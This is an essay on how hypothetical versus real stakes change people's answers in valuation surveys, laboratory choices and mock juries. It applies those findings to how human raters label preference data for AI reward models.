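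Cheap talk scripts, which warn people that they tend to exaggerate, often lower stated values. But in studies that also observed real choices, one script reduced the bias without removing it, and another produced reductions that were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. One study found that the script worked only for people who considered the task easy. The warning also has to match the direction of the error. In the waiting experiment, people had said too little, so this warning would probably have made their answers less accurate. A developer who wanted to warn raters would first need to know which replies they overrate.

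Another remedy is to ask people how sure they are and count an unsure "yes" as a "no". In one study, stated donations exceeded real ones overall, but not among people who were very certain of their answer. *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, by Little, Broadbent and Berrens, covers 96 studies. About 60% of the comparisons in them showed a statistically significant gap between real and stated values. Certainty corrections lowered the probability of such a gap by about 68 percentage points, and cheap talk lowered it by about 44.

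These are large effects, but researchers have not agreed on how sure a respondent must be for an answer to count, and the wrong correction can increase the bias. Discarding unsure labels from preference data would remove some guesses, but it would not help with the confident false reply about the televisions, which a rater may choose without any doubt.

Some researchers ask respondents to swear on their honour to answer truthfully. In one auction, people under oath bid more sincerely with imaginary money than others did with real money. Three of four choice experiments found that an oath did not change stated values. Those three had no real payments to compare with, so there may have been no bias for the oath to remove.

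Giving people time to think sometimes improves their answers. In one study, people who had a night to think about vaccines contradicted themselves less and stated lower values, and later health studies reported reductions of up to about 40%. But when researchers asked people in Africa what payment they would accept for joining a public hygiene programme, those who had time to think gave answers further from what people later accepted.

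### Making the survey count

*Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2007) treats a survey as a kind of vote. Standard economics doesn't predict how people will answer a survey that nobody will use, because every answer leaves them equally well off. If respondents care about the subject and believe their answers might influence a decision, they have a reason to tell the truth.

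Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, turned this into a short proof. Suppose a survey asks whether the government should plant trees at a stated cost to each citizen. Let *U*₁ be the value to a respondent of having the trees and paying, and *U*₀ the value of having neither. Answering untruthfully changes what the respondent can expect by

$$\Delta = \big(p_{\text{untrue}} - p_{\text{true}}\big)\,\big(U_1 - U_0\big)$$

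where each *p* is the probability of the planting after that answer. For someone who wants the trees at that price, the second bracket is positive. The untrue answer is "no", which makes the planting less likely, so the first bracket is negative and the respondent loses. For someone who doesn't want them, both signs flip and the respondent loses again.

How much influence a respondent has changes how much they lose by answering untruthfully, but they never gain by it. Nobody has to pay at the time of the survey, because knowing they might have to pay later gives respondents the same reason to be honest. The proof requires that the government can enforce the payment, that the question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project, and that more "yes" votes never make the project less likely.

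Carson and Groves's theory implies that any chance of influencing the outcome is enough, while Lomasky's account of voting implies that the chance has to be large enough to outweigh the pleasure of expressing an opinion.

Vossler and colleagues tested in Quebec how influence over the outcome affects people's votes. Each participant voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees, 300 to 1,000 metres long, on farmland along a stream or a road. Each proposal would cost the participant between 10 and 75 Canadian dollars. In the first group, a 12-sided die selected one proposal after the vote, and two ten-sided dice then gave a number from 0 to 99. If the percentage of "yes" votes was at least that number, everyone paid and the trees were planted; otherwise nobody paid. This rule gave every vote some chance of deciding the outcome.

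A second group voted with real money under a less transparent rule, and a third did so under a rule the researchers did not disclose. In the fourth group no money changed hands, and the researchers said only that they would share the results with policymakers. The three paying groups valued the trees about equally. The fourth group valued them differently, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers excluded participants who saw at most a weak chance of influencing policy.

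So people can answer much as they would with real money if they believe their answer counts. They need to believe it has more than a weak chance of counting, which fits Lomasky's account better than the strict version of the theory. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and people who trust the government to listen may also value trees differently.

Convincing respondents that a survey has real consequences is harder than telling them so. Penn and Hu found less bias in studies that stressed real consequences, and Zawojska and Czajkowski argue that surveys are consistently valid when they meet Carson and Groves's conditions. Later tests gave less consistent results. A review of remedies by Haghani and colleagues describes scripts that made people more likely to believe a survey would have influence but had mixed effects on the values they stated. In one study of renewable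 energy, people who believed more strongly that the survey would affect policy stated higher values, while those who believed more strongly that they would have to pay stated lower ones.

An AI company could still try this with raters at almost no cost by naming the product, saying roughly how many people use it, and explaining that the labels will shape what those people read. The third group in Quebec answered like the first without knowing how the researchers would count the votes, so this may work even if raters don't understand reward models. Workers like Katya, whose managers spoke only of "the client", have little reason to believe that their choices affect anyone. But the renewable energy study suggests a risk, because raters would feel they had influence with no prospect of having to pay.

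Raters who know how their labels are used might also try to steer the model. Vossler and colleagues' proof for a series of votes requires that each vote affect only one possible policy. Preference labels don't meet this condition, because they all feed into the same reward model. A rater who finds the chatbot long-winded could mark down a better but longer reply, hoping to make its replies shorter in general. One such rater could have made a difference among InstructGPT's 40 but would hardly make one among thousands.

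### Valuing for oneself and judging for others

The people in these studies mostly judged what things were worth to themselves. The proof assumes that respondents know which outcome they prefer, and someone buying a steak can usually say whether tenderness is worth $2. A rater, however, has to judge what would be good for another person. Believing that the label matters gives the rater a reason to report an honest opinion, but it doesn't provide the facts needed to form a correct one.

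Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, discuss research suggesting that people who believe a survey will have influence may answer out of a sense of responsibility for others instead of stating their own preferences. This is a problem for an economist who wants to know what something is worth to each respondent, but it may help a company that wants raters to look after its users.

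Some surveys already ask people what the average person would choose. The values implied by their answers are usually lower than those they give for themselves, in one study only 60% as high. Haghani and colleagues describe a comparison with actual grocery store purchases, where asking about the average person reduced the bias but did not remove it. The question seems to help most with goods that people feel they ought to buy, such as organic beef.

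OpenAI advised InstructGPT's raters to consider which reply they would rather receive themselves. Asking them instead which reply the user would choose might reduce the influence of their own pleasure in approving a kind answer. But a rater who correctly predicts that a shopper would at first prefer a confident "yes" will still pick that reply.

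## Laboratory choices with real and imaginary stakes

Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, unlike whether a tender steak is worth $8. A company that pays raters for accuracy hopes the money will lead them to get more facts right. Economists have tested whether such incentives work, using sums far larger than a rater's likely bonus.

### Pay, effort and accuracy

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave puzzles to 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget can fund very large stakes. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two of a different type with a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus was $1.30 for some students, a normal amount for a laboratory experiment, and $130 for others, more than the typical student's monthly income.

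One puzzle concerned breast screening. Of the women who attend at age 40, 1% have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 0.078$$

or about 8%. Most people's answers are far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is. Another puzzle was about a bat and a ball that cost 110 shillings together, with the bat costing 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. A third asked which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. One version of the rule was about numbers and colours, and another was about under-age drinking in a bar.

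The shares of correct answers were roughly as follows. Each row but the last two also includes a second problem of the same type.

| Puzzle | No bonus | $1.30 bonus | $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Cancer test, in percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Cancer test, in numbers of women, with a diagram | 25% | 25% | 32% |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 12% | 19% | 14% |
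| Cards, drinking in a bar | 53% | 59% | 62% |

Students spent about 40% longer on each question when offered a $130 bonus than when offered $1.30. The bat-and-ball questions were the only ones on which the larger bonus improved accuracy by more than chance could explain. The larger bonus did not reduce anchoring on arbitrary numbers. The comparison with no bonus is less reliable, because the unpaid questions always came first and practice may have helped with the later ones.

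The results differed from the forecasts that Enke and colleagues had collected from 68 economists and economics students. On average, the forecasters had expected accuracy to rise by about a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one.

The researchers argue that extra effort helps people reject a hasty answer but doesn't teach them a method they lack. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can add up the prices and see the mistake. Someone who doesn't know how to combine the percentages in the cancer puzzle can't check their answer that way. Within each level of pay, an extra minute of work was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers.

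Raters may lack skill as well as motive and facts. The students had a motive, and the screen showed everything they needed to solve the cancer puzzle, but most did not know how to use it. A rater comparing two replies about a medical test could be in the same position. A bonus would not make up for the lack of training that most workers in the union survey reported.

Results from older experiments are similar on average but differ widely between tasks. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied pay, and the most common result was no change in average performance. They chose the studies partly from those they already knew, so their counts are only a rough guide.

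Pay helped most on tasks where attention alone improves the result. In one study, people read a list of 28 checks that a company might make on its accounts. Those paid for each correct answer later recalled an average of 12.0 checks, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When the two groups only had to recognize the checks on a new list, they scored 16.3 and 15.8, so paying per correct answer made almost no difference.

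Pay sometimes made people less accurate. In another study, researchers asked participants to predict which students had won honours and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66% right. Those who earned ten cents for each correct answer tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right. The difference is small, but a developer who gives raters a good marking scheme and then pays them for accuracy might see a similar effect.

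Camerer and Hogarth also describe a separate analysis of 47 studies, mostly of clerical work. Forty-one measured how much people produced, and most found that higher pay increased output. The six that measured quality found quite weak effects. Rating is partly clerical work, so paying by the label will probably produce more labels, but not necessarily better ones.

Hypothetical pay is a poor substitute for real pay when a task takes effort. *Real incentives really matter* (Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis, 2026) compared how hard people worked when payment for results was real, when it was hypothetical, and when it wasn't mentioned. Hypothetical payments produced slightly more effort than no mention, but much less than real ones, even when the researchers enormously inflated the hypothetical sums. People also worked harder for a higher flat fee, even though the fee didn't depend on their effort.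 Paying for results produced the same effort for far less money.

This seems at odds with the Nairobi result, where students spent as long on a puzzle for no pay as for $1.30. They probably did so because puzzles are fun, at least for people who volunteer to solve a few. Camerer and Hogarth likewise warn that volunteers bring their own motivation, and that money matters more once a dull task has reduced that motivation. A rater on the fortieth pair of replies has probably lost more of it than a student on the fourth puzzle. So the better argument for accuracy bonuses is that they may keep raters checking facts late in a shift, if the facts can be checked and the raters know how.

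### Patience and small gambles

Many choices have no right answer. Preferring €10 today to €12 next month is not a mistake, but people may report that preference truthfully only if the money is real. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, with 2,038 people in Spain, Nigeria and Britain. Each person made 20 choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later. The researchers paid everyone in one group according to one randomly chosen decision, one person in ten in a second group, and nobody in the third.

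The groups were about equally patient. On each of four measures, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.18 standard deviations from the group that was certain to be paid. A difference that large would put the average person in one group at about the 57th percentile of the other.

The method section of *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* explains why the researchers had expected the clearest gap between paid and hypothetical choices when one option was money today. A real promise of money next month can fail, which gives people a reason to take the cash now, but an imaginary promise carries no such risk. Real payment can therefore distort the time preferences it is meant to measure. Brañas-Garza and colleagues' 2020 draft, written before they added the British data, had concluded that paying one person in ten changed people's choices, but the larger sample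 showed no such effect.

*On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments* (Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for risk. The final sample of 821 private investors, 244 professional investors and 628 students made four kinds of choice between gambles. In one, they decided how much of €24 to put into a project that would either return two and a half times the investment or lose it all. Some participants received only a fixed fee, and others also received what they won in one of the tasks. Students played for a quarter of the investors' sums.

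In 10 of the 12 comparisons, real money made no significant difference. The exception was a list of ten pairs of gambles, on which professionals and students were more cautious with real money, by about 0.27 standard deviations. But among the professionals, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.42 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed effects of 0.27. In Camerer and Hogarth's older studies, real money often made no difference to people's gambles, but when it did, it also nearly always made them take fewer risks.

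Both studies compare averages. As Fitzgerald objects, an average can stay the same while the effect of some feature of the options changes. Hackethal and colleagues warn against extending their result to high stakes, to what people say they would pay, or to behaviour that makes people look good.

### A month's income, real and imagined

Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, tested high stakes with 955 students in Nairobi. They used two choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953. In the first, a person can have

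- A: a sum *X* for certain, or
- B: a 10% chance of five times *X*, an 89% chance of *X* and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second, the person can have

- A: an 11% chance of *X*, or
- B: a 10% chance of five times *X*.

According to expected-utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, a person gives each prize a value *u*, weighs it by its probability and picks the option with the higher total. If getting nothing has a value of zero, someone should take A in the first choice when

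$$u(X) > 0.89\,u(X) + 0.10\,u(5X)$$

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(*X*) from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(X) > 0.10\,u(5X)$$

This is also the condition for taking A in the second choice, so a consistent person picks A both times or B both times, however cautious they are. Many people instead take the certain sum in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Allais thought they would do this when the sums were large compared with their wealth, because certainty itself would then matter a great deal to them.

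Gneezy and colleagues set *X* at 100 Kenyan shillings, about 80 cents, or at 10,000 shillings, about $80 and a month's income for the median participant. The top prizes were therefore about $4 and $400. Some students chose for real money and others imagined the same sums. The researchers measured violations of the theory by how much more often students took the safer option, A, in the first choice than in the second:

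| Stakes | Took A, first choice | Took A, second choice | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Low, imagined | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| High, imagined | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

People were less consistent with the theory when the real stakes were larger, whereas economists who blame such results on small payments would expect the opposite. The measure counts only the difference between the numbers of violations in each direction. Among students imagining high stakes, 38% switched from A to B and about 8% from B to A, so 46% broke the rule in total.

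Imagining high stakes produced behaviour closer to that under real high stakes than paying small sums did. Violations differed by 6.7 points between imagined and real high stakes, and by 14.3 points between low and high real stakes. The students' median decision times were also similar for imagined and real high stakes, at 136 and 137 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for low real stakes.

The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks in the table. A direct test could not rule out chance as the reason the 6.7-point gap was smaller than the 14.3-point one. The advantage of imagined stakes was clearer when the researchers looked at how often people took the safe option in each choice separately, but they had not planned that test. Students with imaginary money also answered both questions, while those with real money answered only one. The researchers had a good reason, since paying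 for one of two choices at random would have made the "certain" sum uncertain.

Students underestimated how cautious they would be with a month's income at stake. In the second choice, 17% took the safer option when the money was imaginary and 32% when it was real. With 80 cents at stake, people instead overestimated how cautious they would be.

For an AI developer, this is a reason to be wary of small bonuses that depend on outcomes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a single company's shares, and raters compare a bold reply with a cautious one. To give raters a stake, the developer raises or lowers their pay by a thousandth of whatever the recommended investment earns or loses. The raters are then choosing as they would with a very small sum. In Nairobi, 15% of students took the certain sum when it was 80 cents, and 56% did when it was a month's income. Raters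 with such a bonus would probably favour bold advice more than the asker, whose savings are at risk.

It might be better, and would certainly be cheaper, to tell raters how much the asker could lose and what that sum means to the asker, such as eight months' rent, and ask them to imagine risking it themselves. The developer should still expect raters to be somewhat too bold. A bonus for getting a checkable fact right is different, because it doesn't shrink the decision the rater has to imagine. The Nairobi students were choosing for themselves, though, and people may take different risks with a stranger's savings.

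Imagined stakes don't always replace pay. Students in Nairobi thought a little longer about one or two interesting choices when they imagined the stakes, but Drobner and colleagues found that people put in little effort even for huge imaginary sums. A developer might therefore tell raters what is at stake for the asker and still pay them properly for careful work.

### When someone else receives the result

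Raters choose for other people, and the standard laboratory version of such a choice is the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) had 1,195 people in Britain divide £1 online. As in the study of patience, they paid everyone, one person in ten or nobody, depending on the condition.

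People gave away about 42% on average in all three groups. More of those with imaginary money chose an equal or nearly equal split, and slightly fewer gave away everything or nearly everything. Their answers therefore varied less than the others', although the researchers had expected people with nothing at stake to answer more haphazardly. A rater with nothing at stake could similarly default to whatever looks fair or moderate, and those answers would appear consistent without reflecting much thought.

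The researchers then repeated the game with £5 and 308 new participants. People now gave £1.57 on average when the money was real and £2.05 when it was imaginary. Those with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave £2.12, much like those playing for imaginary money. Camerer and Hogarth had found the same tendency in older dictator games, where people usually kept substantially more when the choice was real. Apparently, £1 was too little to make people selfish. But the £5 game took place four years later, its participants were on average more than twelve years older, and it left out the tasks that had come before the £1 game, so these differences could also have contributed.

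A further test, with 299 people, suggested that many participants don't take "hypothetical" to mean that no one will be paid. Before dividing an imaginary £5, they estimated the chance that someone would really receive money. When the instructions called the payments hypothetical, the average estimate was 30%, and fewer than three in ten people were sure there was no money. When the instructions asked them to imagine the situation, the average was 40%. It fell to about 10% only when the instructions said plainly that the money was not real.

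The published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), suggests that this confusion may explain why real and hypothetical groups often look so alike. The confusion directly affects the patience study, whose British participants made their choices about time in the same session as the £1 game. Many in the "hypothetical" group may have thought they might be paid. Misunderstandings were probably less common in Nigeria, where an interviewer read out the instructions and often explained them.

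In the confusion test, people who read the word "hypothetical" gave £1.64 on average, much closer to the £1.57 given with real money than to the £2.05 given under the same kind of instruction two weeks earlier. The question about payment, which came just before the decision, may have made them think of real money. Whatever the reason, a change in wording or an extra question can apparently change how much people give by about as much as real money does.

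The dictator game also differs from rating because real stakes make generosity cost the chooser money. A dictator who gives away £2 has £2 less, but a rater who prefers a kind reply loses nothing, whether the reply goes to a million users or to nobody. Even if their labels counted, raters would therefore still have the pleasure of being generous while other people bear the consequences.

Experiments on harm come closer to testing consequences for others. In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) let people keep money or give it up to spare another person painful electric shocks. People facing the real decision acted much more selfishly than people given a bare hypothetical version predicted they themselves would. In a second study, the researchers gradually added detail to the imaginary situation, and people's answers moved towards real behaviour. Part of the original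 gap therefore came from how little people knew about the situation they were imagining. This is a reason to show raters the asker's circumstances as well as the question.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested a choice with pain rather than money at stake. It adapted the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants stood before two cages of live mice and believed that a painful shock was about to hit the cage with five. They could press a button to redirect it to the cage with one. No mouse received a shock. In the real version, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only read about the situation said they would. People's answers to traditional written dilemmas did not predict what they did in front of the cages.

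Since nobody in the mouse experiment gained or lost anything, selfishness cannot explain the difference. When people thought animals would really suffer, more of them chose the smaller total harm, even though it meant causing it themselves. But people in the real version also saw the mice, while the others read a description, so the two versions differed in vividness as well as consequences. FeldmanHall and colleagues' second study suggests that vividness could account for part of the gap. Some participants may also have suspected that the shocks were fake. And making a choice about mice is very different from judging advice to a person.

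### The same label, sorted by task

A rater who ranks two replies may be doing several of these tasks at once. The table groups the laboratory results by task and gives an example of when a rater would do each one.

| What the task asks for | What real stakes changed | Example in rating |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | Enke and colleagues saw more effort, but better answers only where a hasty mistake was easy to spot | Whether any of the televisions has 8K resolution |
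| One's own taste | Little on average for small sums, but Gneezy and colleagues found much more caution when a month's income was at stake | How much risk a reply about savings should recommend |
| A decision that affects others | Less giving when generosity cost enough, and more willingness to harm one mouse to spare five | Whether a blunt reply is worth the distress it causes |

A developer could ask raters about these things separately and treat each answer differently. An accuracy bonus makes sense for the televisions if raters can open the table of features. For the savings, describing what the asker stands to lose would probably help more than a few extra cents. The blunt reply is harder because nobody can check a rater's guess about its effect until the asker has read it and acted on it, so a bonus can't reward accuracy at the time of rating.

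## Mock jurors and real jurors

A juror, like a rater, makes a decision whose consequences fall on someone else, here a defendant who may go to prison. Courts keep jury deliberations secret, so psychologists can almost never listen to them and mostly study mock jurors. Mock jurors read or watch a case, usually an invented one, and give a verdict they know will change nothing. Jury researchers call this difference between real and mock jurors consequentiality, meaning whether a decision has real effects or the people making it believe it does.

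Juries are a closer comparison for rating than steaks or gambles, because jurors normally gain or lose nothing from the verdict in either real or mock trials. American judges have still taken the difference between mock and real jurors seriously. In 1986 the Supreme Court gave little weight to studies suggesting that juries without opponents of the death penalty convict more readily, partly because the participants "were not actual jurors sworn under oath".

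### Conviction rates

In *Jurors of the Absurd?*, Bornstein and McCabe (2005) found only five studies, all from between 1974 and 1986, that had directly tested whether consequences change jurors' decisions.

Diamond and Zeisel (1974) ran the only such experiment at real trials. At ten criminal trials in Illinois, they seated two extra juries alongside the real one. One was picked at random from the jury pool, and the other was made up of people the lawyers had rejected. All three juries watched the whole trial, received the standard fee and deliberated in separate rooms, but only the real jury's verdict counted. The extra juries tended to convict more often. But ten trials are very few, and the lawyers had chosen only the real jury, so the difference may come from who the jurors were.

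In the other four studies, students judged a fellow student, and the researchers led some to believe the case was real. Wilson and Donnerstein (1977), in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, got the opposite result to Diamond and Zeisel's. In three experiments about a student accused of stealing an exam and passing on the questions, people who thought they were deciding the student's fate convicted more often than people who knew it was research.

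Kerr, Nerenz and Herrick (1979), in *Role Playing and the Study of Jury Behavior*, found no significant difference in verdicts, recommended sentences or deliberation time between mock jurors and students who believed they were judging a real vandalism case. To make the case convincing, an accomplice in a coat and tie played the co-chairman of a disciplinary committee, and the organisers excused another accomplice, who was posing as a juror, supposedly because she had read about the case in a newspaper. The students who believed the case was real did think their decision mattered much more to the defendant than the mock jurors did.

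Suggs and Berman (1979) asked students what penalty a plagiarist should get. Some thought the case was hypothetical, and others thought the head of their department wanted advice on a real one. On average, the two groups chose equally severe penalties.

The fifth study, *Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts* (Kaplan and Krupa, 1986), used 215 students and a case of cheating in an exam. According to its abstract, students who believed the case was real were more likely to convict, but Bornstein and McCabe record no overall effect, only an increase in convictions when the evidence was weak and the students themselves chose the punishment.

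### Which facts the jurors used

A reward model learns from rankings, but conviction rates provide little information about them. If mock jurors were more lenient with everyone, the ranking of defendants would stay the same. The ranking could change if mock jurors held an unpleasant character against a defendant more than real jurors did, which would be an interaction bias.

According to Wilson and Donnerstein's abstract, the defendant's character affected judgements of guilt when the consequences were hypothetical but not when students thought they were real. Character affected the recommended punishment in both groups. The defendant's physical attractiveness affected neither judgements of guilt nor recommended punishment in either group.

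Yet Bornstein and McCabe's summary table lists no interaction for this study. They may have overlooked it or applied a stricter standard. A factor can have a statistically significant effect in one group and not in the other without the effect differing significantly between the groups. The abstract doesn't report a direct test of that difference, so the result suggests interaction bias but doesn't prove it.

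Suggs and Berman's students provide another hint. Their penalties were equal on average whether they thought their opinion might count or knew that it wouldn't. But when they thought it might count, they gave milder penalties if someone had testified to mitigating circumstances. When they knew that it wouldn't, neither the testimony nor its source or credibility made a reliable difference.

Both results fit the idea that people with nothing at stake weigh the substance less carefully. Believing the case was real made students respond less to the defendant's character in one study and more to relevant testimony in the other. In Wilson and Donnerstein's third experiment, students who believed this also remembered more of the facts. But nobody seems to have repeated these studies in the decades since, and two supportive results among five small studies could be due to chance.

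### How much proof is enough

Decision theory offers one explanation of why consequences might change conviction rates. Let *p* be the probability, in a juror's view, that the defendant is guilty. Let *C*ᵢ be the cost of convicting an innocent person and *C*₉ the cost of acquitting a guilty one, written with an *i* and a *g* in the formula. Convicting risks the first cost with probability 1 − *p*, and acquitting risks the other with probability *p*. A juror who wants to keep the expected cost low should convict when

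$$(1-p)\,C_i < p\,C_g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_i}{C_i + C_g}$$

According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 91%. If it is twenty times as bad, the probability needed rises to about 95%.

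Bornstein and McCabe reason that a severe penalty makes a false conviction worse, so jurors should demand more proof. That could explain why Diamond and Zeisel's real juries, with a defendant's freedom at stake, convicted less often than the extra juries. MacCoun replies that acquitting a guilty defendant is also much worse in a real trial. If both errors are 100 times as serious, jurors should demand the same amount of proof as they would in a mock trial. MacCoun sees no particular reason why the seriousness of one error should increase more than that of the other.

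Kaplan and Krupa's students judged someone accused of cheating in an exam they had all taken, so they may have been especially reluctant to let a cheat go unpunished. The researchers offered this as a possible reason why their results differed from Diamond and Zeisel's. It is plausible, but they suggested it after seeing the results, and a formula with two adjustable parameters can fit a rise in convictions as easily as a fall. The students also had more of a stake in the case than a juror should.

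The formula does fit another of Kaplan and Krupa's results. Students convicted least often when they believed the case was real and an authority controlled a severe punishment. A juror who cannot soften the penalty has more reason to fear convicting the wrong person. But students who set the penalty themselves chose harsher ones than students who only recommended one to the authority, so they don't seem to have wanted control in order to be lenient.

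A mock juror's mistaken verdict harms no one, whether it convicts or acquits, so both harms are zero and their ratio sets no threshold for conviction. Mock jurors have to imagine the harms, and many seem to. Bornstein and McCabe report that most take the task seriously and that their discussions become heated. In an experiment by Vidmar, mock jurors acquitted most often when the only alternative was a conviction for first-degree murder. Freedman and colleagues objected that graver charges often require more evidence, which the mock jurors in such studies didn't get. When Freedman's team made every charge equally hard to prove, heavier penalties no longer reduced convictions.

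Raters face the same problem when two replies differ in how cautious they are. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a pain, and one reply advises seeing a doctor today while the other suggests waiting a week. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that a needless visit does the asker 1 unit of harm and a week's delay in treating a serious illness does 49. The asker should go if the chance of serious illness is above 2%. A rater who is comfortable and healthy may imagine that the delay would do only 9 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 10%. If the real chance is 5%, the asker should see a doctor today, but the rater prefers the reply that suggests waiting.

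MacCoun's argument applies here too, because a rater who underestimates both harms by the same proportion still arrives at 2%. The ranking goes wrong only if raters find one harm harder to imagine than the other. That seems likely in this example, since most people have wasted an afternoon at the doctor's and far fewer have had a serious illness that went untreated.

### Who believed the cover story

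Four of the five studies depend on students having believed something false. Suggs and Berman asked the students who were supposed to think the case was real whether they doubted it. 30% had no doubt, 53% had some, 15% had strong doubts and 1% were sure it was invented. 64% also doubted that their opinion would affect the decision. Their study is therefore weak evidence about whether consequences change the average penalty, because many of the students in the "real" group may have felt there were none.

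Wilson and Donnerstein reported no such check, although their participants had signed up for a psychology study to earn extra credit. Kaplan and Krupa excluded three students who saw through the deception, but they may have asked only for general comments, which could easily have missed other students who saw through it. The best evidence that participants believed the deception comes from Kerr and colleagues. Only seven of their 108 "real" jurors expressed suspicion or confusion, and those seven said they had treated the case as genuine to be safe.

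The most convincing deception was therefore the one with no detected effect. But 108 jurors make up only a modest number of juries, so Kerr and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference. They also studied verdicts on only one case, so their results can't show whether consequences change how people rank several cases.

### Real consequences without deception

Cahoy and Ding (2006), in *The Stakes Matter*, found a way to give mock jurors real consequences without lying to them. Business students read about a company that had infringed another's patent on a method of producing a medical protein, and had to work out the damages for each of six periods. The researchers wrote the case so that each period had one legally correct answer, which students could find only by reading the facts and the law carefully.

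One group simply answered. For the other group, a researcher put $100 on the table and explained that one answer from one student, both picked at random, would decide where the money went. If the answer was correct, all of it would go to a charity for seriously ill children. If the answer was off by 20%, the charity would lose $20. In the first experiment, the researchers gave the lost money to a student they recruited outside the building. In the second, they deliberately wasted it by buying expensive coffee and throwing it away, including $83 worth of beans that went into the classroom bin after one wrong answer.

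Students also saw what percentage of earlier participants had supposedly given each answer. For half the questions, the researchers made a wrong answer look like the majority view. They analysed only those questions, since on the others a lazy student could answer correctly by following the majority. They also dropped one question from the first experiment because its wording was ambiguous.

| Question | Correct, nothing at stake | Correct, charity at stake | Gave the false majority answer, nothing at stake | Gave the false majority answer, charity at stake |
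|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, period 5 | 36% | 64% | 40% | 21% |
| First experiment, period 6 | 44% | 61% | 24% | 21% |
| Second experiment, period 3 | 30% | 47% | 42% | 44% |
| Second experiment, period 5 | 36% | 59% | 52% | 28% |
| Second experiment, period 6 | 42% | 56% | 39% | 19% |

In the second experiment, students with the charity's money at stake got an average of 1.6 of the three questions right, compared with 1.1 for the others. They gained nothing themselves from being right, and both groups had the same facts, so the difference suggests that concern for someone else can make people more accurate. Any one answer had only a small chance of counting (1 in 168 in the first experiment, where 28 students answered six questions each).

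The evidence is weaker than Cahoy and Ding's own tests imply. Each group had between 25 and 33 students, and the tests treated the percentages in the group with nothing at stake as exact. Under a standard test that allows for chance in both groups, most of the individual differences are inconclusive, although all five are in the same direction. The explanation of how the money would be divided also stressed that each question had a correct answer, and that emphasis alone may have helped.

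Cahoy and Ding explain the effect with a simple model of what a juror gets out of the work. Leaving out personal benefits from the verdict itself, it is

$$U_{\text{real}}(e) = m + s + j(e) - e \qquad\qquad U_{\text{mock}}(e) = m - e$$

Here *e* is effort, *m* is pay and any other fixed reward, *s* is the satisfaction of having done a civic duty, and *j*(*e*) is the satisfaction of a just result, which grows with effort. For a mock juror, effort is only a burden, so the model predicts as little of it as possible. That prediction is too pessimistic, because over a third of the answers in the table from students with nothing at stake were correct, and those took work. The model would fit better with a small *j*(*e*) for people who like being right or who imagine the parties to the case.

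A rater's equation probably resembles the mock juror's more than the real juror's, with a penalty for displeasing the reviewer. A developer could add something like *j*(*e*) by donating to charity when raters are accurate, but, like a bonus, this would work only for labels with known correct answers.

### Answering to someone

Real jurors also sit in open court in front of the defendant, take instructions from a judge, and may have to confirm their verdict individually if the lawyers ask. A typical mock juror fills in a questionnaire. Psychologists call the kind of pressure real jurors face accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to others.

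MacCoun summarises research on accountability by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that people tend to move towards an audience's views when they know them. People who don't know the audience's views tend to criticise their own reasoning in advance, because they can't tell which objections will come. If they learn only after deciding that they must justify themselves, they look for arguments that support their decision. MacCoun adds that a trial audience rarely has a single view, because defendants who face overwhelming evidence usually plead guilty instead of going to trial.

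Raters can usually guess what the reviewer wants, so they have little need to criticise their own reasoning. A developer could change this by telling raters beforehand that they will have to explain some of their choices, without saying who will hear the explanations or which answers that person prefers. If raters were asked to explain only after choosing, they would mostly make excuses for their choices.

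People can be accountable for how they reached a decision (the process) or for how it turned out (the outcome). An experiment by Kruglanski and Freund (1983), described in Stillwell's *Placebo Trials*, combined the two. Participants listened to a recording about a job candidate, half flattering and half unflattering, and predicted how well the candidate would do in the job. Some expected to explain their prediction to their group and to have it compared with the candidate's actual success. Others were told that they would not learn how the candidate had done or how the group had judged. Those who expected to answer for their prediction relied less on what they had heard first.

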